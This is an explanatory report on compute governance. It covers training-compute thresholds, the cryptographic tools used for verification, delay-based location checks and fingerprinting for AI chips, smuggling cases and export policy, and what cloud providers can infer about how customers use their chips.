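# Compute governance: its technical questions, and what they draw from information security and cryptography

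## What is compute governance, and why does it need security and cryptography?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI through those chips and the data centres that house them. Governments already do this. The United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Public programmes in the United States, Britain and the EU pay for AI supercomputers, partly so that university researchers can work with large models.

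Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of text or other data through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions. In inference, the finished model responds to users' requests. One training run takes far more compute than one response, but there are so many responses that most AI compute goes to inference. Rules have so far focused on training because the compute used to train a general-purpose model is a fair early indicator of its capabilities.

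### Why chips make a workable lever

AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is by far the easiest of these to govern. Most later work builds on their argument, which rests on four reasons.

Large-scale AI computing is detectable. In early 2024 a leading AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. The buildings can cover several football fields, and they need permits and large power connections. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a known data centre does not show whether it is training a model or hosting ordinary business software.

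Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Data and algorithms lose this property once published, because anyone can easily copy them. For example, the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth. Turning those measurements into a good rule is harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A800, a chip that complied with the American export limits of October 2022 but could still handle complex AI work. It sold well in China until the United States tightened the rules a year later.

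Finally, the supply chain is very concentrated. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, that it depended on lithography machines built only by the Dutch firm ASML, and that NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design. A government that wants to know where advanced chips go therefore has only a few companies to ask.

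Sastry and colleagues graded the inputs to AI on these four properties. They rated compute "high" on all four and no other input "high" on any. The grades are their own judgement, but it is hard to dispute that compute differs from data and code, which can be copied freely.

The paper describes three ways to use compute to govern AI: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means that a government learns who is building advanced AI, for instance through reports from cloud companies or a registry of chips. Allocation means directing compute towards some users or purposes, as a subsidy does, or away from others, as an export ban does. Enforcement means backing a rule with control over the hardware, which could go as far as chips that stop working without a valid licence. The paper does not endorse all of these uses, and its authors differ widely on which would be desirable.

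The law regulates most products only by how people use them. According to the paper, this approach would be hard to enforce for finished AI models because they can be copied. A copy runs on a small fraction of the hardware used to train the model, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and a thief who stole one would be unlikely to follow the rules. During training, however, the model still depends on a large, visible machine.

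The case for compute governance also has weaknesses, and Sastry and colleagues list many of them. Some narrow models could be dangerous even at small scale. Monitoring can intrude on privacy, and controlling chips concentrates power in whoever controls them. Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes a weaker one as developers learn to get more from each chip.

### Counting a training run

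The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform in bulk. For the language models in common use, a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. The rule ignores some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the count should include only the active ones.

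Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The same model would have been below the 10²⁶ operations at which an American executive order of October 2023 required a report. A later order revoked that order in January 2025.

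The same total can be calculated from the hardware. Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second and need about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days, to finish the run. They cross the European threshold after 18 days. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 16,000 chips draw about 20 megawatts before cooling and networking.

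The two ways of calculating the total matter because they use information available to different people. Only the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, but an outsider might be able to learn the number of chips, the number of days and the power.

### Why a rule on compute becomes a security problem

Suppose the developer wants to avoid the extra duties, so it reports 4 trillion tokens when it used 15 trillion. The formula then gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, and nobody could detect the lie from the report alone. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of the engineering behind such rules, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on what developers choose to report. None has built an independent technical means of checking the figures.

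The obvious remedy is to give an inspector full access to the training data, code, logs and weights, but this would expose the developer's most valuable secrets. A regulator that collected them from every company would be an attractive target for theft. Sastry and colleagues warn that even reported compute figures could attract commercial and state espionage, and that staff who left the regulator for a competitor could take knowledge with them. Inspection between rival states is even harder, since neither would open its military computing to the other.

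A useful check therefore has to work against someone who may be cheating, and reveal as little as possible beyond the answer. A check that did both would be useful beyond domestic regulation. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, raises the possibility that a state could show it had used nearly all its AI compute in line with its commitments, leaving little for anything else. This would not require a list of forbidden projects, but it would require a trustworthy figure for the state's total AI compute, and therefore a way to find undeclared chips.

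The technical questions that follow fall into three groups:

- Assurance about chips and their use: where the chips are, who uses them, what they compute, and whether they keep to agreed limits.
- Secure data centres: how to build and run a site so that spies, saboteurs and dishonest insiders cannot get at the models or interfere with the machines, including any devices that inspectors have installed.
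- Defence against cyberattack, above all the theft of weights. A thief with a copy of the weights skips the training run, and with it every rule that attaches to training compute.

These questions draw on different fields. Reuel and colleagues include a guide that points specialists to the open problems closest to their own, and its entries on compute and model theft are below.

| Open problem | Cybersecurity | Cryptography | Hardware engineering |
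|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying workloads | | yes | yes |
| Verifying where chips are | | yes | yes |
| Verifying what chips compute | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardware mechanisms for AI security | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardware that resists tampering | | | yes |
| Enforcing limits on the use of compute | yes | yes | yes |
| Preventing the theft of models | yes | | yes |

This reading guide has loose boundaries, but it shows that cryptography appears wherever one party has to convince another of something and is absent where the task is to keep an intruder out of a building, a network or a chip.

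### The cryptographic tools

Nearly every proposal involves what cryptographers call a prover, the party that makes a claim, and a verifier, the party that checks it. In the example, the developer is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. A chip can also be a prover, when it reports on itself to a server.

A **hash function** turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026), it is extremely difficult to find a second file with the same hash, and infeasible to recover the file from the hash alone. A hash can therefore serve as a file's fingerprint, which will no longer match if even one digit changes in a log of many gigabytes.

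To make a **commitment** on the day of training, the developer combines its log *m* with a long random number *r* and gives the regulator only their hash, *c* = H(*r*, *m*). The regulator learns nothing about the log from the hash. If an inspector asks for the log a year later, the developer hands over *m* and *r*, and the inspector recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. Without *r*, if the log were only a token count, the regulator could discover it by hashing every plausible count until one matched. A commitment prevents the developer from substituting a different log later, but not from committing to a false log, and much of the research on verification addresses that problem.

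**Key pair and digital signature.** A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The keys are mathematically linked, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To sign a message, the owner applies the private key to the message's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the owner signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature doesn't show that the message is true.

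Challenge and response prevents a chip's owner from passing off an old signed message as a new one. Without it, if a chip signed "I am running approved software" in March, its owner could change the software and send the same message again in June. The verifier therefore starts each exchange by sending a fresh random number, the challenge, which the chip must sign along with its report. The verifier rejects a replayed message because it contains the wrong number.

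A signature identifies a particular chip only if the private key cannot leave that chip. Manufacturers can fuse a private key into the silicon during production and certify the matching public key. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has such keys and uses them to sign reports about the software it booted with. But anyone who extracts the key can make another machine pass for that chip.

In a **zero-knowledge proof**, the prover convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Stanford review gives the example of a buyer who proves that she has enough money for a purchase without disclosing her balance. In principle, a developer could prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without revealing the model's parameters or data. For runs of that size, the amount of computation needed to produce the proof is a serious obstacle.

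None of these tools protects a system that is weak elsewhere. An attacker who cannot break the encryption will usually go around it, for example by reading a message before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient decrypts it. Similarly, a chip can sign its reports correctly and still report false counts if someone has altered its firmware. Compute governance therefore needs information security as well as cryptography, and the two are difficult to separate in practice.

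### Who might cheat

How strong a mechanism has to be depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of attacker, and many of the later arguments about hardware depend on the differences between them.

A company that wants to avoid the burden of getting a licence or filing a report will mostly attack the system's logic. It might modify firmware, restructure its jobs to look like something else, or exploit a flaw in a chip's licence check. Existing techniques can in principle deal with much of this, chiefly chips that start only if the manufacturer has signed their software.

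A well-funded criminal group, or another non-state actor in a country that leaves it alone, can also attack the chip physically. It can measure tiny changes in power use to work out a secret key, or disturb the voltage at the right moment to make a check fail. Equipment for such attacks is sold commercially. The H100's protections were designed for cloud customers who share a machine, and they do not defend the chip against an owner with a laboratory.

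A state can also open chips, probe their circuits and edit them with an ion beam, but it would struggle to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious danger, because a back door inserted during design or manufacture affects every chip in the production run.

He concludes that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, or impossible to interfere with. For companies and criminal groups, it should make cheating cost more than compliance. Against states, it should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on a similar principle when it puts seals and cameras on nuclear material. This standard is attainable, unlike perfect protection, but it requires that inspectors be allowed in to look for the traces.

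### How the field developed, and how ready its tools are

Sastry and colleagues credit Hwang with one of the first accounts, in 2018, of what compute means for the governance of AI. By 2021 researchers had made the physical argument for governing compute, which is that hardware takes up space, draws power and comes from few suppliers. The work of that period was exploratory and barely covered how to check compliance. In 2023 Shavit proposed a concrete scheme in which chips keep records of training for inspectors to examine later. The broad case for using compute to govern AI followed in February 2024, and that July Reuel and colleagues included the verification and security of compute in a wider catalogue of unsolved technical problems. They called many of the tools in it hypothetical and did not claim that solutions were feasible. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary of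 the catalogue by the European think tank interface, describes using hardware mechanisms for verification as largely unproven.

In April 2026, Ansari assessed the feasibility of the proposals. He grouped them into 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rated each on a four-step scale of readiness. Several appear at more than one level because an easy version of a mechanism can be ready years before a demanding one.

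| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; classifying the jobs of cooperative customers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing based on reports |
| Near-term | Classifying jobs despite evasion; identity checks on customers; locating chips by signal delay; chip registry | Signed reports from existing commercial chips | Limits on cluster size outside the chip; broad controls on chip production |
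| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip | Attesting to training jobs; proof of training; a sealed processor that guards the chip; signed reports that withstand a state | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Networking limits built into chips |

Ansari then asked which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by industry. Domestic regulators have legal power over the companies concerned, so the tools in the upper rows are enough for them. A treaty between states that distrust each other relies on the third row: counting operations on the chip, proof of training, guard processors and off-switches. He judged these mechanisms, which treaties need most, to be the least mature.

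That finding deserves some caution because the ratings are one author's reading of published work, without input from a panel of experts, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress than they have disclosed. The mismatch is also only partial. Physical inspection, which rates highly for treaties, is available today, as is coarse monitoring of power use. Neither can show what a chip computed, and doing so still needs research.

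Even so, such on-chip mechanisms would take years to deploy. Ansari relies on an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the firms began in 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between 2032 and 2035, and a treaty signed before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, power meters and trade records.

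## How can anyone check where the chips are?

When an American company applies for a licence to export AI chips, it states where they will go. After the chips are exported, officials mostly have to trust the buyer to keep them there, and this has worked badly. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million NVIDIA H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

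Smugglers usually go through a third country. A shell company or distributor in a place like Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). Recent cases fit it. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). In August Taiwan charged several people over 74 servers worth roughly $40 million, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. Investigators have also looked into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, but nobody has publicly established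 the allegations against it, according to Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair*.

### Measuring distance by delay

GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but it suits this job badly. Satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. A chip that works out its position from its internet address or from nearby phone masts is about as cheap to fool. Delay-based location verification relies on the travel time of a signal instead. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, describes the idea, which in its simplest form has four steps:

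1. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops timing when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so

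maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore when they are in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away. A challenge from a landmark in Singapore takes at least 13 milliseconds to reach them, and the reply takes at least another 13, so the chips cannot answer in under 26 milliseconds, however good the connection. A chip in Singapore can answer much faster. If its reply arrives 3 milliseconds after the landmark sends the challenge, the chip is within 300 km of the landmark and cannot be in China. It could still be across the border in Malaysia, because the method only limits how far the chip is from the landmark.

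The challenge has to be random, because if the owner could predict it, a machine in Shenzhen could send its reply early and seem closer than it is. The chip also has to sign quickly, since each millisecond it spends signing adds 100 km to the circle's radius.

IAPS worked through two cases using real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which put the chip within 933 km of the landmark and made a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which put the chip within 4,848 km. The second result would not prove that the chip was in China, but it would give a regulator good reason to investigate.

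Landmarks have to be closer to the chips where a forbidden country is nearby. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a landmark there can confirm that a chip is outside China only if the chip replies within 6 milliseconds. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so the limit there is 1 millisecond. A few landmarks would be enough for all of South America or Africa, but IAPS expects East Asia to need roughly one for each major city or subregion.

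Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested how the density of landmarks affects precision. They rented GPUs and timed signals between them and landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at published positions. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, the smallest circle from 30 landmarks had a radius of 3,168 km, which excluded New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For another machine they used many more devices, and the nearest received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, giving a radius of 79 km. Together the devices placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. One of the 169 devices reported an impossibly short time because its own registered position was wrong, so the landmarks need checking too. They claim these results only for hosts that cooperate.

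### How an owner could cheat

An owner can delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. If a chip in Shenzhen waits 10 milliseconds before answering, it appears up to 1,000 km farther from Singapore. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is near, but a slow one could mean that the chip is far away, that its connection is poor or that the owner is delaying the reply. IAPS therefore proposes a fixed time limit. If a chip misses it, the regulator treats the chip's location as unproven, so the owner gains nothing by stalling.

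Such a limit causes false alarms because internet traffic does not take the shortest route. A signal's round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is some nine times as far away. An honest owner with a bad connection can fail the test repeatedly.

Finding a chip's location is harder than showing that it is outside a forbidden country. The system has to combine several delays into one estimated position, and the chip's owner can distort that estimate by slowing the replies. IAPS cites experiments in which added delay moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping notice. An attacker who takes over the landmarks can also falsify their measurements. In one study, controlling a third of them was enough to shift the result by about 700 km. Landmarks inside a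 rival state would give more precise positions, but that state's agents could gain access to them.

Owners can also shorten delays by leasing dark fibre, cable that avoids the detours and queues of public traffic. IAPS estimates that such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost very roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. This would defeat a check based on ordinary internet speeds, but a signal would still take at least 26 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. A radio or laser link might be faster, since light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond and would make the round trip in 17 milliseconds. A regulator could use that speed as its limit, but IAPS found in rough trials that more than half of legitimate chips might then fail the check.

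The method works only if the private key stays inside the chip, because it locates whatever device holds the key. Someone who extracted the key could put it on a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer every challenge on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

### What it costs and what it misses

Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen landmark servers at most would cover the world, and that the scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the upper end, 40 servers would cost $120,000 to install and $260,000 a year to run.

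Later estimates are much higher. Transformer reported an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same range, plus up to $1 million for new firmware. These costs are still small compared with smuggling cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some landmarks could also be existing servers, as in a demonstration on H100s that used servers Google already rents out.

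The bigger weakness is that the check works only if a chip is running and connected to a network. A chip cannot reply while it is switched off in a warehouse or shipping container, and smugglers typically divert chips in transit, before anyone has installed them. If a chip never reports, or stops reporting, a regulator has a reason to investigate. But by then the chip may already be in China, and some chips that don't report will be broken or waiting for a data centre to open. The check also does nothing to stop anyone from using a chip unless the chip can be shut down remotely.

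### Recognising a chip without its key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tries to remove the dependence on a secret key. Manufacturing leaves slight differences between chips of the same model, and these affect how quickly each part of a chip gets access to shared memory. Tee and Happel's program makes the chip's processing units compete for access to a shared counter. In each round, every unit waits for a short, varying time, then reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows its place in the order. The list of these numbers over many rounds is the chip's fingerprint.

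To stop an owner from replaying an old fingerprint, the program starts from a number called a seed. The seed determines how long the units wait, and each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip goes on sale, someone runs the program with many seeds and stores the fingerprints. A landmark can later send the chip an unused seed, time the reply, and compare the returned fingerprint with the stored one.

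The program was tested on 24 NVIDIA H200s rented from a cloud service. It ran ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the stored record and the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval that extends down to 98.5 percent.

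This is good evidence that the fingerprint can distinguish chips of the same model, at least in small numbers. Using it to locate them is harder, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and a signal's round trip from Singapore to Shenzhen adds only 26 milliseconds, less than 1 percent of that. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or the owner made the program run 1 percent faster, the landmark could no longer distinguish the two cities. Tee and Happel acknowledge the problem and mention overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) as one way to exploit it.

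A weekly check over five years needs 260 unused seeds for each chip. Registering them at eight runs per seed would occupy the chip for about 100 minutes before sale. Nobody knows yet whether the fingerprints survive years of use, transport and temperature changes, or whether a skilled attacker could simulate a chip fast enough to forge them.

Alpay and Alpay tried another kind of fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The fingerprint stayed almost unchanged during six hours at full load. However, the two GPUs it distinguished were different products, so the experiment does not show that it can tell apart two chips of the same model.

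### Inspectors, cameras and recalled chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare measuring delay with five other location checks that could be working within about a year under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Similar methods are | Low | Not invasive |
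| On-site inspection | Yes | High | Invasive |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Similar methods are | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Similar methods are | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | No | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | No | High | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on judgement and did not test the methods. "High" means that even a well-resourced buyer with links to a state would find the method difficult to evade, and "low" means that a moderately resourced buyer could defeat it alone. Their "high" for delay-based verification seems too generous, because Brass and Aarne thought moderately advanced adversaries could still manipulate it.

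On-site inspection is also rated "high", and a 2026 criminal case shows how it can fail. American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a US company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. GZERO Media puts the value of the servers at $510 million. According to the indictment, when inspectors came to see equipment that had already gone to China, the men showed them non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. GZERO Media adds that the smugglers allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

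Fake labels can fool an inspector who checks nothing else. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also check the identity of the people who receive them, confirm that the machines work, and look for signs of tampering on the labels. A stronger test is to switch on a sample of the chips and have each sign a challenge with its key, which a dummy chip cannot do. Inspectors also need to know how many chips a site should hold now, but BIS's records mostly show how many an exporter has shipped over the years.

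It also matters who does the inspecting. NVIDIA requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept visits, but GZERO Media reports that the inspectors are often local salespeople from NVIDIA and Super Micro, who have an interest in further sales. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS-accredited independent auditors to do some of the inspections, but no such system exists.

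Random return requests would let BIS check chips without visiting them. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The deadline would make it hard to fly a diverted chip back from China in time. If a company has diverted a tenth of its chips, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one diverted chip. If it has diverted only one in a hundred, reaching the same chance takes about 300 requests.

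Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more should not disturb them much. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. The registry is the difficult part, because it would have to track chips that foreign companies resell, and those companies' governments might not cooperate. Embassy staff would also need secure storage and enough training to spot a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number.

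Inspecting chips by video costs less than sending auditors to the site. BIS could arrange for fixed cameras, each in view of another so that nobody could tamper with one without being seen. Or an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gave directions. Either feed could be faked, since AI can now generate convincing video in real time. The auditor can make this harder by asking the employee to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

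Export documents are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to forge, but they can still reveal patterns. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, used records to map several routes into China, including the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. It could trace only small sums on other routes, such as $13.4 million of chips sent through countries including Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and smugglers have reason to keep their records vague. American auditors also cannot easily reach a company that resells chips, and the original seller is liable for what happens to the chips only if it knew that the buyer meant to divert them.

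The methods work best together. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, concluded in 2026 that physical inspections and delay-based checks were the two best options, and that delay-based checks were more cost-effective. They recommend delay-based checks for most chips, plus a small number of inspections. Avellar and Grunewald reach much the same view, reserving visits for risky exports and suspicious results. Combining the methods makes sense because each can catch what the other misses. A dummy server might fool an inspector, but it would fail a delay-based check because it cannot sign a challenge. Chips that have never been switched on cannot answer a challenge either, but an inspector can find them in a warehouse.

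Inspections of declared sites can miss what is happening elsewhere, however good the inspectors are. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared, and missed the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. Chip inspectors who visit only the addresses on export licences could likewise miss chips held at other sites.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

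American law does not yet require location verification for chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require it for the advanced AI chips that already need export licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026, and El Español still described it as a bill in mid-November.

The bill allows any "feasible and appropriate" method. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a paper supporting the bill, companies could use software, firmware or hardware, and possibly on-site inspections. They would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere other than the place on its licence application. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, stresses that the location data would go to companies, and that the government would hear about it only when there was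 credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits state surveillance but relies on sellers to report their own customers.

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a full feasibility study before it legislated. Critics also doubted that companies could meet the bill's 180-day deadline, since major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. The objection about timing is weaker if the work needs only software. James Petrie, a specialist in compute security at the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that NVIDIA's processors already contain the necessary key, and IAPS has estimated that a roll-out could take as little as six months.

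A more lasting objection is that foreign customers may not trust a chip that reports on them. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about possible back doors, and buyers elsewhere might turn to Huawei if its chips become good enough. A delay-based check works without a back door or an off-switch, but customers would have to believe this.

In late 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, NVIDIA was developing optional software that customers would install themselves. It estimated a chip's location from the communication delay between it and NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's tool for this kind of monitoring, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI would have to use it, so that the Commerce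 Department could audit which chips they had and where. NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

The announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are impractical, but their coverage is still modest. Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025 is several times 100,000, though it counts H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. The requirement also applies to known cloud providers, while a shell company that plans to ship its servers straight to China has no reason to install anything.

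An American export rule of November 2026 deals with such companies earlier. It requires licences for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* explains. The first four were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest. Licensing lets officials examine the buyer before the chips leave and gives them a declared location to check afterwards. At a public hearing in early December, the Senate was still asking how so many chips had reached China.

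## What can cloud providers learn about who uses their chips and for what?

A company that cannot legally buy an advanced AI chip may still be able to rent one. In autumn 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, had gained access to about 2,300 banned NVIDIA chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. A location check would not have helped, because the chips were meant to be in Indonesia and stayed there.

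In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold only their computing power to such a company.

For regulators, renting out chips has one advantage over selling them. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a seller can choose a chip's first destination but cannot directly control where it goes next, whereas a cloud provider can refuse customers from particular countries. The provider also keeps the machine, so it can watch how a customer uses it and cut the customer off.

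*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks do to combat money laundering. Providers would secure their sites, keep records, verify what customers tell them and deny service to those who break the rules. The scheme would apply only to the few customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Most of it looks feasible with what providers have today. The main exception is checking the details of a customer's code or data, which a provider cannot currently do without seeing them.

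### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Providers already collect a good deal of information so that they can send bills, maintain their machines and detect fraud.

| Record | What a provider can infer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and chip-hours | The most computing the customer could have done | How hard the chips worked |
| Network layout | Whether the chips could work together on one large job | Whether they did |
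| Power draw | When the chips were busy | Whether the work was AI |
| Traffic volume | Whether chips were exchanging data with each other or with outside users | What the data was |
| Account and billing details | Who pays | Who is behind the payer |

These records are enough for a rough estimate of a customer's computing. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

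Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a customer rents 4,000 of them for 60 days, the total is about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and 1.04 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent. Only the second figure exceeds the EU's threshold. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, but if it cannot measure utilisation, it must assume a value or estimate one from power draw. Assuming a high value would catch more of the runs that exceed the threshold, but it would also flag some customers who stayed below it.

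Power draw is a coarser guide when the only meter covers the whole building. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about as much as 15 servers with eight H100s each. It would barely show in the readings of a 20-megawatt site. A much larger run would show, but so would a climate simulation or a financial model running on the same number of chips. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based check would mistake such work for AI training.

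### Telling training from other work

Training and inference use chips differently. During training, the chips process a batch of data, exchange results, update the weights and repeat the cycle, often for weeks. Power use and traffic between the chips therefore stay high and follow a regular pattern. During inference, the load rises and falls with user demand, and more of the traffic passes between the chips and the outside world.

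A workload classifier is a program that learns patterns of hardware use from jobs whose type is already known, then uses them to label new jobs. It can use power and network activity across a cluster, and how busy each chip's cores and memory are. It can also use the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, since neural network computation consists largely of this operation.

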